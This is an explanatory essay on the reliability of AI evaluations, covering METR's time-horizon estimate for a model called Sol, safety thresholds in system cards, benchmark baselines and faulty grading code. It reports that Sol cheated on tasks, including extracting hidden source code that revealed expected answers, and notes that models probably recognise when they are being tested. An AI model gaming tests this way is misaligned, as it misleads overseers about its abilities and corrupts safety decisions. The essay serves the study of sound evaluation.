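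Sol's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its standard rule counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

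The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the top of the confidence interval under the standard rule is eight times the bottom. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5–40)" would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Sol's comparison with other models also depends on the rule. At 11.3 hours, Transformer puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

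Each rule for scoring a run in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model.

METR handled the choice about as well as an evaluator can by naming its standard rule, calculating the alternatives and publishing all three results. An outsider would also need METR's verdict on each run to re-derive the figures, because they depend on what is counted as cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

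METR still concluded that Sol had not reached the "Critical" capability threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The judgement therefore didn't depend on the unstable number, but outsiders can't fully re-derive it without those scores.

### What developers publish about their thresholds

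Developers usually explain their safety decisions in a system card or model report, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is unusually easy to examine because it gives a threshold for most of its tests. The table lists five of these thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Basis given with it | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
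| Virology questions | 22.1% correct | Experts' average score in the test's own paper | Above, as was the previous model |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on over 80% of questions (27 of 33) | Scores from a 2024 experiment with people, but no reason for 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Four tests of biology skills | Human level on all four | Human scores, but no reason for requiring all four | Reached on three |
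| Hard software bugs | Over 50% of 42 problems, averaged over ten runs | The capability threshold refers to "a majority of tasks" | 16.6 of 42 |
| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of trials above a set accuracy | Purpose of the test, but no reason for 20% | 15 of 46 trials (33%) |

The virology threshold is the easiest to re-derive, because anyone can look up the experts' score. It was of little use by the time of Opus 4, since an earlier model had already passed it. The software threshold can be traced to the wording of Anthropic's policy, but the match is loose, because the policy concerns tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours and the test includes any task that takes more than one hour.

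The threshold of 27 out of 33 is more puzzling because it seems to require a model far better than an expert. If ties are rare, a model as good as a typical expert would beat that expert on about half the questions. Anthropic described Opus 4's score of 17 as "well below the threshold of concern", although a model equal to an expert would score about the same. Anthropic also warned that human grading made this test unreliable.

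Sampling error affects these thresholds as well. Sonnet 4 passed 8 of 29 trials (28%) on the data task, and Anthropic counted it as above the 20% threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would do at least that well about one time in five. Such an error would be on the side of caution, because the threshold is used to rule out an ability. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it. Once both models had passed, Anthropic stopped treating the task as a valid way to rule anything out. That is sound, but a developer that retires easy tests this way needs harder ones to replace them.

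Some of the card's assessments have no fixed threshold. Anthropic says its "creative biology" test lacks a clear one. It treats a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence that the new model is safe, but admits that such comparisons can hide a gradual rise past an important level.

The uplift trial tested how much Claude helps people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The study guide *Primers • Claude 4* gives the results as 25% ± 13 for the internet group and 63% ± 13 for the group with Opus 4. The uplift was therefore 2.53 times, which Anthropic considered close enough to the limit of 2.8 that it could not rule out the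 need for ASL-3. If the two averages were at opposite ends of their stated ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so a trial this small can't show whether the model is above or below the limit.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI could not tell where the trial's thresholds came from. They point to another of its thresholds, a fivefold uplift for "significant additional risk", which would require a score of 125% on a baseline of 25%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the scale. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the available tests left the risk plausible.

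The derivation matters more for Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70 times, than for Opus 4, where doubt about the threshold led to more protection. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections on the grounds that it was below the thresholds of concern, so a threshold set too high would have left the model with too little protection.

### A reporting standard and the criticism of developers' reports

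*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for this kind of disclosure, with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. To meet the criterion on thresholds in full, a developer must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous capability is present or absent, justify them briefly, and state whether it set them before or after the run. To meet other criteria, it must report a measure of uncertainty and the evidence that would have changed its overall conclusion. STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly chosen threshold if it explained the choice.

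In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports concretely specified what evidence would have falsified its conclusion. They found Anthropic's thresholds for individual tests informative, but Anthropic did not directly state how the results would combine to indicate a higher or lower risk. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety staff and considered the staff's objections before finalising the assessments. They covered only three reports, all from spring 2025, and their general impression was that such reports were becoming more detailed, so their findings may not hold for reports from 2026.

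Zach Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint more bluntly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why those results fell short of the threshold. OpenAI also argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level cybersecurity challenges, but one model had solved 70% of them and OpenAI did not say what success rate would count as sufficient.

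AI Lab Watch also describes a scoring choice at Google DeepMind that had much the same effect as moving a threshold. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Some readers defended the developers in the discussion under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. One argued that Anthropic's very high thresholds were reasonable because current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so high scores overstate what a model can do in practice. That is a coherent reason for setting a threshold above expert level, but it is the reader's reason, and the same reader criticised Anthropic for not explaining its own.

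Anthropic publicly defended the Opus 4 decision by saying it did not need to know for certain whether the model had crossed the threshold. When it activated ASL-3, it explained that its policy allows it to release a model under a higher standard than it is sure is needed, and to remove the protections if it later concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold. Other developers soon took a similar position. According to Stein-Perlman's August 2025 follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The old rule-out thresholds for biology therefore matter less for those models, since the safety claim now depends on the safeguards. The developers need thresholds for how well the safeguards must work.

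A developer can also keep the threshold and change what happens when a model reaches it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the July 2026 edition of an AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", a charge outsiders could make only because the companies had put the earlier commitments in writing.

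### Tuning until the tests pass

A developer can weaken a threshold without changing it by testing new versions of its model until one passes. Suppose the invented laboratory produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of its model, each with a true safe rate of 93%, and releases the first one that passes the 95% rule. Each checkpoint has about a one in six chance of passing. If the results are independent, the laboratory has a 52% chance of finding one that passes within four attempts. Any model released this way will have scored at least 95%, although its true safe rate is still 93%.

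The laboratory would probably also train each new checkpoint on the failures of the last one. Once trained to correct its eight unsafe responses, the model might score 200 out of 200 and still comply with the same requests when they were worded slightly differently.

Developers should fix the faults their tests find. The model may well improve as a result, but the old test can no longer show by how much. Red-teaming, in which testers invent new attacks as they go, is harder to train against than a fixed list, but it can have a similar weakness if the laboratory keeps revising the model until its testers run out of ideas. Redwood Research thinks tests for deceptive behaviour are less reliable than developers present them as being, partly because models probably recognise when someone is testing them.

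A laboratory can reserve a set of requests for one final test. This works if the model passes, but if it fails, the laboratory will try to fix it, and the reserved set will then have influenced development. The laboratory then needs fresh requests for the next attempt and a public count of the attempts so far, because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the seventh with the same score.

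### Preregistration, sensitivity analysis and the role of judgement

A developer preregisters a threshold by recording it and the rule behind it before the test, either in public or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented developer that tells two government institutes in advance which results would raise its model's risk tier. The model moves up a tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with its help. The institutes can later confirm that the developer followed the rule. A developer can also share details this way when they are too dangerous to publish.

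Preregistration stops a developer from moving a threshold after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure that the threshold is a good one. Zhu and Zhang found that one of the preregistered pass marks in their stability tests was practically out of reach, a mistake that was visible because they had set the mark in advance.

A more basic objection is that every threshold is partly a judgement, so none is precise enough for people to re-derive exactly. The objection has some merit. Anthropic writes that there is no "bright line" at which AI autonomy becomes concerning, and for one of its biological assessments it relied on an expert's written report instead of a fixed threshold. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for weighing the evidence as a whole, and that such a process is harder to preregister. They suggest that developers publish an "indicative" set of results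 that would signal a substantial rise in risk, which they could revise and would not be bound by.

The objection is strongest for capability thresholds, where there is little data and the consequences are hard to quantify. Even there, a developer can record who made the judgement, what evidence they had and whether anyone disagreed. A second group of experts could then set a threshold from the same evidence, and readers could see from any difference how much the number depended on the choice of experts. The objection is a much weaker excuse for leaving a response cut-off unexplained, because a few hundred labelled responses are enough to test one.

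Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under other reasonable choices, which shows when a choice needs to be justified. The exact cut-off hardly matters if a model passes at every reasonable value, but if it passes at 0.50 and fails at 0.45, the release depends on the cut-off and the laboratory should explain why it chose that number. The laboratory should also preregister the range of cut-offs it will test, along with the threshold itself, because if it tried only cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.60, it could truthfully report that the model passed at all of them.

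## Missing, unrecorded and weak baselines

To enforce a rule that a new model may score at most one point below the previous one, a laboratory must have kept the previous model's score. That stored score is one of three kinds of baseline, each used to answer a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Example for the refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference file: stored results of an earlier run | Has the score changed? | The earlier run's 193 safe responses out of 200 |
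| Trivial baseline: the score of a system that does nothing useful | How much of the score takes no ability? | The safe rate of a model that returns empty answers |
| Comparison baseline: the score of a serious alternative | Is the new system better than what people could use instead? | The safe rate of another laboratory's model on the same requests |

The refusal test has a reference file but no trivial baseline, and it needs one. A model that returned 200 empty answers would probably score close to 100%, because the judge would find no harm in them. This useless model would then pass the release rules and be recorded as an improvement on the earlier run.

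### A reference file that exists on one machine

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a version control system that records changes and lets other people copy the project. A file called .gitignore lists what Git should leave out. Results folders are often on that list because output files are bulky and change with every run. This is harmless unless the reference file is also in the results folder, in which case people who copy the project won't get it.

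The laboratory's check might look like this, with counts of safe responses in place of percentages:

```
safe = run_suite(model)
path = "results/reference.json"      # .gitignore lists results/

if exists(path):
    passed = safe >= load(path) - 2  # 193 - 2 = 191
else:
    save(path, safe)                 # this run becomes the reference
    passed = True
```

On the author's laptop, the file exists and contains 193, so a new model needs at least 191 safe responses to pass. Suppose the next version gets 190 and fails the check on the laptop. A colleague then copies the project from Git and runs the same command. Her copy has no results folder, so the code takes the second branch, stores 190 as the new reference and reports a pass. A score of 190 also meets the 95% rule, and the release goes ahead.

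The comparison never takes place on a server that starts from a fresh copy each time and deletes it afterwards, which is how many teams run their checks. On a machine that keeps its files, later versions have to come within a point of 190 instead of 193. The 95% rule limits the damage here, but a suite that relied only on the comparison would accept any score.

The author gets no warning, because the check works on the laptop, Git's status command doesn't list ignored files by default, and the server's log shows a pass. The check gives the least protection to an outside reviewer, who has to start from a fresh copy.

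The second branch has a legitimate use, because the first run of any suite has no predecessor. The mistake is to let one command both create the reference and test against it. A safer version stops when anything is missing or doesn't match:

```
ref = fetch("refusal-reference.json")   # stop if absent
require hash(ref) == APPROVED_HASH      # committed with the code
require ref.task_set == run.task_set
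require ref.judge == run.judge
passed = run.safe >= ref.safe - 2
```

If the reference file is small, the laboratory can commit it to Git. If it is too large, the laboratory can commit its hash, a short string computed from the contents, and store the file elsewhere. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique in a system that has a language model write graders. The system records a hash of every input, so each package of materials can be traced to its exact inputs. A separate command should create or replace the reference, and a second person should approve the change as they would a code change.

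The file should also identify the run that produced it, with the model, judge, task set, code version and date, and it should contain the verdict on each request. A fall from 193 to 192 could mean that one response became unsafe, or that seven did while six others became safe. If *b* requests went from safe to unsafe and *c* went the other way, the standard error of the change over *n* requests is

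√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

which is 0.5 percentage points when one verdict changed and 1.8 when 13 did. With only the two totals, nobody can tell which applies.

It is unknown how often evaluation projects leave out their reference files. The closest evidence comes from Angermeir and colleagues, who tried to rerun published work and could run only five of 18 promising studies, partly because some materials were incomplete. Their result doesn't show whether any of the missing files was a reference file, or whether a check passed because one was missing.

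### Reference files that nobody reads or that no longer apply

A reference file can be in Git and still have no effect. The code may look for it under an old name, or somebody may have switched off the comparison during debugging. A reviewer can test for this by changing the stored count to 200 in her own copy and rerunning the check on saved outputs. The check should now require 198 safe responses, so if 192 still passes, the code isn't using the file.

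A stale reference is harder to catch because the code still reads it and makes a comparison, even though the test has changed since the reference was recorded. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents such changes in τ²-bench, which tests agents on requests from simulated customers, between release 0.2.0 (October 2025) and release 1.0.0 (March 2026). In the earlier release, a retail task passes if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has given any required information. In the later release, 112 retail tasks also use an LLM judge to check written statements about the conversation, although only 40 have any statements to check. The developers also edited some tasks without changing their identifiers.

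The code would therefore match old results to new ones item by item and compare two different tests without reporting an error. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* avoids this by labelling every result with its release and comparing results only within the same release.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared fixed versions of the code and found that a revision called τ³-bench had also altered 29 of the 50 airline tasks. An evaluator with earlier results could compare models on the 21 unchanged tasks, but these are too few to detect any but a large difference. Rerunning the old model on the revised tasks is better, if that model is still available.

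### What an agent scores for doing nothing

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and how developers report their results. They assessed ten benchmarks in depth, chosen from those that major AI companies had used since January 2024 or that had won academic awards. A benchmark earned one point for each item it satisfied, and the team ran experiments to confirm suspected flaws. Seven of the ten had problems with their tasks, seven with their grading and all ten with their reporting.

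The best-known result is that an agent can pass many of the refusal tasks in the original τ-bench by exiting immediately. In these tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader checks that the database ends in the right state and, for some tasks, that the agent's messages contain certain text. A refusal should leave the database unchanged, and many of these tasks require no text, so an agent that exits immediately meets every check.

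That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another useless agent, which printed the whole database, passed 40% and 9.6% respectively, because it also satisfied graders that searched for a short string such as "4".

The idle agent compares better with real agents on τ-bench's stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent completes a task on all of *k* attempts. A real agent's score tends to fall as *k* rises because the agent sometimes makes mistakes, but the idle agent does the same thing every time and stays at 38% for any *k*.

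A baseline this high makes ordinary results hard to interpret. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on 50 τ-bench airline tasks, and at least seven of the scores were below 38%. GPT-5 got 30% and DeepSeek R1 got 10%. Those models could probably do many things an idle agent can't, but they lost points on tasks they would have passed by doing nothing.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on the leaderboard, passing 27 of 50 tasks. An idle agent passes 19. If Opus passed all 19 of those, it completed 8 of the other 31 (26%). If it passed none of them, it completed 27 of the 31 (87%). Finding the actual number requires the task-level verdicts. A common correction for guessing, (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), where *s* is the score and *t* the trivial baseline, also gives 26%, because it assumes that the agent passed every task the idle agent did. Reporting separate scores for the 19 tasks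 and the other 31 is more informative.

τ-bench is an extreme case. In WebArena, a test of using websites, an idle agent passes 4.4% of the tasks, partly because the LLM judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". Even so, few developers publish the figure. In Zhu and colleagues' assessments, only one of the ten benchmarks reported a trivial baseline, and that was GAIA, which gave results for a search engine. Yet the idle agent is about the cheapest system anyone could test, while the 54% result cost the leaderboard $180.

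A checklist doesn't replace running the idle agent. Zhu and colleagues use that agent's 38% on τ-bench as their example of a benchmark whose tasks don't require the intended ability, but their detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks on all ten items about its tasks. It loses points for the flaw only under grading, so someone who read just the task score would have thought the tasks were sound.

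The opposite check is to run a solution already known to be correct, which should pass every task. OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had no automatic solver of this kind. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. They report that this lowered a leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Because 13 of 46 is 28%, this is the largest drop possible, and it would occur only if the agent could otherwise have completed all 13 broken tasks.

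### Whether the benchmarks have improved

Developers have fixed some of these faults. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of its graders had credited an agent with a successful attack whenever the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. The error had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

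An agent that does nothing still does well on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Zhang and colleagues audited 146 of its airline and banking tasks by running attempts they knew to be right or wrong. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and in 23 of those the grader checks nothing else, so doing nothing earns full marks. If the airline tasks they audited were the usual set of 50, an idle agent would score 46% on them, more than it did on the original τ-bench.

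A developer could fix these tasks by checking what the agent told the customer. τ²-bench's later release does this for some retail tasks, but this adds an LLM judge whose own accuracy needs checking. The airline tasks kept their old checks. Zhang and colleagues instead excluded all 24 tasks from their experiments.

Graders in two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, which test work at a computer's command line, did better. They rejected an agent that did nothing on all 72 tasks that Zhang and colleagues could use. But rejecting an idle agent is an easy test for a grader. On another 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near miss, an attempt with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. It caught an average of only 53% of the near misses on those tasks.

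The refusal test needs two trivial baselines, a model that returns nothing and a model that refuses everything. Both would score about 100%, because neither helps anyone. The laboratory should count empty answers separately, to identify the model that returns nothing, and add a set of harmless requests, on which the model that refuses everything would score zero. It could then publish both models' results beside the 96%.

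### Human baselines

Readers most often want a comparison with human performance. Six of Zhu and colleagues' ten benchmarks reported a non-AI baseline, usually a human score. Developers also use such scores to set thresholds, as Anthropic did for its virology test.

Human baseline scores are often less reliable than they appear. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines from AI evaluations, using criteria they drew from research on measurement. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, which undermines many claims of "super-human" performance. They also turned their criteria into a reporting checklist.

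A small sample makes a human baseline imprecise. Suppose five experts average 70% on a test, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of such experts runs from about 51% to 89%. A model that scores 80% has beaten the average of these five, but it may be no better than experts in general.

An expert who works from memory for an hour is also a poor comparison for a model with search tools and ten attempts at each question. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers of chemical and biological tests to report the number of participants, their qualifications, the recruitment method and the resources participants could use. They also ask developers to report any differences between the human test and the model's, and to justify comparing different statistics, such as the best expert's score with the model's average. Reed and colleagues found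 that the three companies they reviewed reported many of the recommended details inconsistently.

Human scores also depend on the answer key. BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, reports 92.96% for a human expert. Zhu and colleagues cite a check of 500 of its tasks that found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. At that error rate, an expert who was always right might score nearer 88%. The two reported figures don't contradict each other, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck and the expert may have taken a different sample of tasks. But they make it risky to treat 93% as the limit of human ability.

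A human baseline makes little sense for some tests, such as the one that counts how many of the 200 harmful requests a model refuses. It is useful for the judge in that test, though. If two trained people agree on only 85% of the borderline responses, a judge that agrees with one of them 84% of the time is doing about as well as a person could. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit the human comparison if they explain why and offer another reference point, such as an earlier model's score or expert judgement.

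### A simple baseline built with more care

A researcher may spend weeks improving a new method but has little reason to spend even a day improving the baseline it is compared with. The new method then appears better because the baseline was weak.

Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) is a method for deciding which of two answers is better. One language model argues for each answer over several rounds, while a judge gives feedback and scores. The original paper reported gains of about 6% to 8% over a baseline in which a judge scored the answers directly. When Tyler Burleigh read about the method, he suspected that this baseline was weak.

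In *Challenging SAMRE*, Burleigh lists faults in that baseline's prompt. It didn't clearly separate the question from the answers, and it made the model add up its own scores. It also had the model judge how well each answer dealt with its "opponent's points", although the answers weren't written for a debate. His stronger version marks off each input, requires reasoning before each score, does the arithmetic in code and uses as many rounds as SAMRE did.

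He tested the three methods on 300 comparisons sampled from MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows how well each method agreed with the human choices. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the Matthews coefficient measures how well each method predicts whether people preferred the first answer. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

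| Method | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger simple baseline | 68.4% | 0.411 | 0.482 |
| SAMRE | 67.0% | 0.369 | 0.401 |
| Original baseline | 62.8% | 0.321 | 0.417 |

The stronger baseline leads on all three measures, and Burleigh reasonably concludes that SAMRE does no better than a well-made simple method. But his claim that SAMRE is worse "by a fair margin" is too strong, because a difference of 1.4 percentage points in raw agreement is about four verdicts, and he gives no confidence intervals. The percentages can't come from exactly 300 comparisons, since 68.4% of 300 isn't a whole number. His code drops any comparison on which a method failed, which probably explains the mismatch with 300, but he doesn't report how many it dropped.

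The rerun also has a weak baseline. In the posted code, the original baseline's prompt contains the literal word "question" where the code should insert the question, so the judge had to compare two answers without the question they were answering. A similar error kept SAMRE's advocates from receiving their own earlier arguments. Both errors favor the stronger baseline, so the 5.6-point gap between the two baselines can't measure the benefit of better prompt writing, and a correct version of SAMRE might close the 1.4-point gap.

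An earlier attempt had a more serious fault. In *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method* (2025), Burleigh reported an alpha of 0.364 for a simple baseline and 0.215 for SAMRE on 500 conversations. But the posted code scored SAMRE with the baseline's prompt, which had no place for the advocates' arguments, so the debate couldn't have affected the scores. The second version's scoring prompt includes the arguments. Readers can find all these mistakes because Burleigh published his code. The mistakes show that a critic's rerun needs the same scrutiny as the original.

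Even in a careful comparison, the size of an improvement can depend on the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave eight coding agents the same language model and measured how well the graders the agents wrote agreed with official ones. On τ²-bench, their own system, a modified version of an agent called OpenCode, reached a kappa of 0.787. Unmodified OpenCode reached 0.563, so their additions appear to help considerably. The strongest alternative, Claude Code, reached 0.726, a gap of 0.061. But Zhang and colleagues also report that two runs of Claude Code with identical settings differed by 0.083, so their system's lead over Claude Code on this benchmark is within the variation between runs.

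### An open model that others can rerun

If a study's only baseline is a commercial model, the comparison may become impossible to repeat when the provider retires or changes that model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends including an open model as a baseline. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy.

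Such a baseline also helps to find the cause of a failed rerun. Suppose the laboratory reports 192 safe responses for its own model and 171 for an open one. A reviewer reruns both a year later and gets 180 and 170. Her copy of the pipeline reproduces the open model's score almost exactly, so the most likely explanation is that the laboratory's model has changed. If the open model's score had fallen by a similar amount, to 158, she would first suspect her own software or the judge.

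This works only if the judge is stable too. A commercial judge may change, so a laboratory that tests an open model should use an open judge, or at least save the judge's replies. Even then, the rerun may not match exactly, because different processors can give different results. The open model should also produce the same sort of output as the main one. If it never writes out its reasoning, for instance, the laboratory won't discover that the grader cuts off long answers.

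Baltes and colleagues point out that developers often keep the training data of open-weight models secret, so a reader may be unable to rule out that such a model was trained on the test. An open model also may not be the best available alternative, so a developer that claims to lead the field still has to compare its system with the strongest commercial models as well as the open baseline.

### Reference outputs that nobody can publish

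Some laboratories will object that their reference outputs are too large or too dangerous to publish. The stored responses to 200 harmful requests may include working instructions for the few requests the model answered. An agent's complete records can take up a lot of space and may contain personal data or a customer's code.

Size is the easier problem, since the laboratory can keep the file in ordinary storage and commit only its hash. It can also publish a table with an identifier, grading path, score and verdict for each response. For the refusal test, the table would have 200 short rows. Readers could use them to recalculate the total, try another cut-off and compare two runs request by request, but not to check whether a particular verdict was right.

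Sensitive content needs restricted access. Baltes and colleagues recommend full disclosure of prompts but make exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. BIRD's developers keep part of their test private and accept requests to evaluate systems on it, so outsiders can get a comparable score without seeing the questions. A laboratory could do the same with its refusal test, or let a government institute inspect the stored responses and rescore a sample. Much of what readers need isn't dangerous, even for the chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from the number of experts who took part or the time they had.

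Publishing a hash of a private file lets the laboratory prove later that it hasn't altered the file. The hash doesn't prove that the results were correct, or that the laboratory didn't choose the most convenient of several runs. It can also reveal the contents of a very short file. If the file contains only the number of safe responses, anyone can compute the hash of every number from 0 to 200 and see which one matches. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and can reveal the string to whoever inspects the file.

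## Grading code that was never tested on real output

A laboratory can keep complete records, justify its thresholds and choose sound baselines, and still publish a wrong score because its grading code mislabels responses. The refusal test has three grading paths, and many evaluations have more. The table lists six common paths, with a shortcut a programmer might take in each.

| Grading path | When a response takes it | Tempting shortcut | Possible result |
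|---|---|---|---|
| Match | It contains an expected phrase or answer | Accept the phrase anywhere in the text | "I can't help with that, but in general you would..." counts as a refusal |
| Test suite | It is code, or an agent has changed some files | Use a few easy tests | Wrong solutions pass |
| LLM judge | No fixed rule can settle it | Accept every verdict | Vague or long answers earn credit |
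| Unparseable answer | The grader can't find an answer in it | Mark it wrong | A capable model looks weak |
| Timeout | The model, a tool or a test takes too long | Mark it wrong | The score depends on the speed of the machine |
| Failed judge call | The judge returns an error or no usable score | Give a default verdict | The default decides the score |

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration alone can move scores on agentic coding tests by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Marking every failure wrong is also incautious on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a low score is reassuring and each timeout therefore makes the model look safer.

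A reviewer should look for grading paths in three states. Some have never run, because no response in any test or evaluation has triggered them. Others have run only with stand-ins, the fake components that replace slow or expensive ones in tests. A third group runs on real output but gives wrong verdicts. Coverage tools, which list the lines of code that ran during testing, can find paths that never ran but not those that ran only with stand-ins, because they count a line as covered whether the judge's reply was real or fake.

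### A perfect score from a broken judge

Suppose the invented laboratory grades a new model with this code:

```
def grade(response):
    if has_refusal_phrase(response):
        return "safe"
    try:
        score = float(ask_judge(response, max_tokens=5))
        return "safe" if score < 0.5 else "harmful"
    except Exception:
        return "safe"      # don't let one bad call stop the run
```

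The programmer limited the judge's reply to five tokens because a score such as 0.9 needs no more. She also wrote three unit tests, which replace the judge with a stand-in:

```
ask_judge = always("0.9");   check grade(instructions) == "harmful"
ask_judge = always("0.1");   check grade(poem) == "safe"
ask_judge = always_fails;    check grade(instructions) == "safe"
```

All three tests pass. The last one even protects the fault, because it would fail if somebody corrected the error handler.

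In the live run, the keyword rule grades 150 responses. The judge's provider rejects the calls for the other 50 because it requires a limit of at least 16 tokens. Berriche and colleagues found a real evaluation that failed for this reason, though the limit applied to the model under test. The error handler returns "safe" each time, and the laboratory reports that its model is 100% safe. If the judge had run and found 20 harmful responses, the safe rate would have been 180 out of 200, or 90%, and the model would have failed the release rule.

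The code that compares the score with 0.5 has run only on stand-ins for real output. The error handler has run on real output, and it gave the wrong verdict for 20 of the 50 responses it handled. A reply such as "0.9 (harmful)" would also cause an error, because the code can't convert it to a number, but no test or run has yet produced such a reply.

A score of 100% might make somebody suspicious. A partial outage would be harder to notice. If a fraction *f* of the judge's calls fail at random, the expected number of safe verdicts is

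180 + 20*f*

and the model reaches the 191 it needs when *f* is 0.55. An outage that affected slightly more than half the calls would therefore turn a clear failure into a believable 95.5%.

Changing the default doesn't solve the problem. If the code drops the 50 ungraded responses, the safe rate is still 100% (150 out of 150). If it counts them as harmful, the rate is 75%. All the laboratory can accurately report is that 50 responses have no grade and the safe rate is between 75% and 100%. If it saved the responses, it can find the rate without rerunning the model by correcting the token limit and rescoring the 50. It is unknown how often published evaluations contain a grading path like this.

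### Five failures in one audit

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a real pipeline that produced believable numbers while several of its parts were broken. The researchers, who also wrote *SafetyRepro*, were testing whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure, by editing the questions and checking whether the score changed only when it should.

They tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, on 200 items from each of five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen, CrowS-Pairs and XSTest. Format edits changed details such as capital letters or the order of the options. Semantic edits reworded the question. Attribute edits changed the property that the benchmark tests, for example by making a toxic statement harmless. For each combination of model and benchmark, they calculated

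*A* / max(*F*, *S*, 0.01)

where *A*, *F* and *S* are the average sizes of the change in score after attribute, format and semantic edits. A ratio above 1 means that the property under test affects the score more than the presentation does. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

They sort the faults they found into five classes. The first is the silent no-op, an edit that never reaches the model. The code that built the prompts ignored one format edit, which changed the style of the labels on multiple-choice options. The team fixed that code, but their newer scorer built its prompts in a different file, which the fix didn't touch. When they measured prompts from the fixed file, the edits left the prompt unchanged in 0.2% of cases for TruthfulQA and 1.8% for BBQ. When they measured the prompts the scorer used, the edits left the prompt unchanged in 100% of cases for both, which would make a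 model look stable because it received the same prompt twice.

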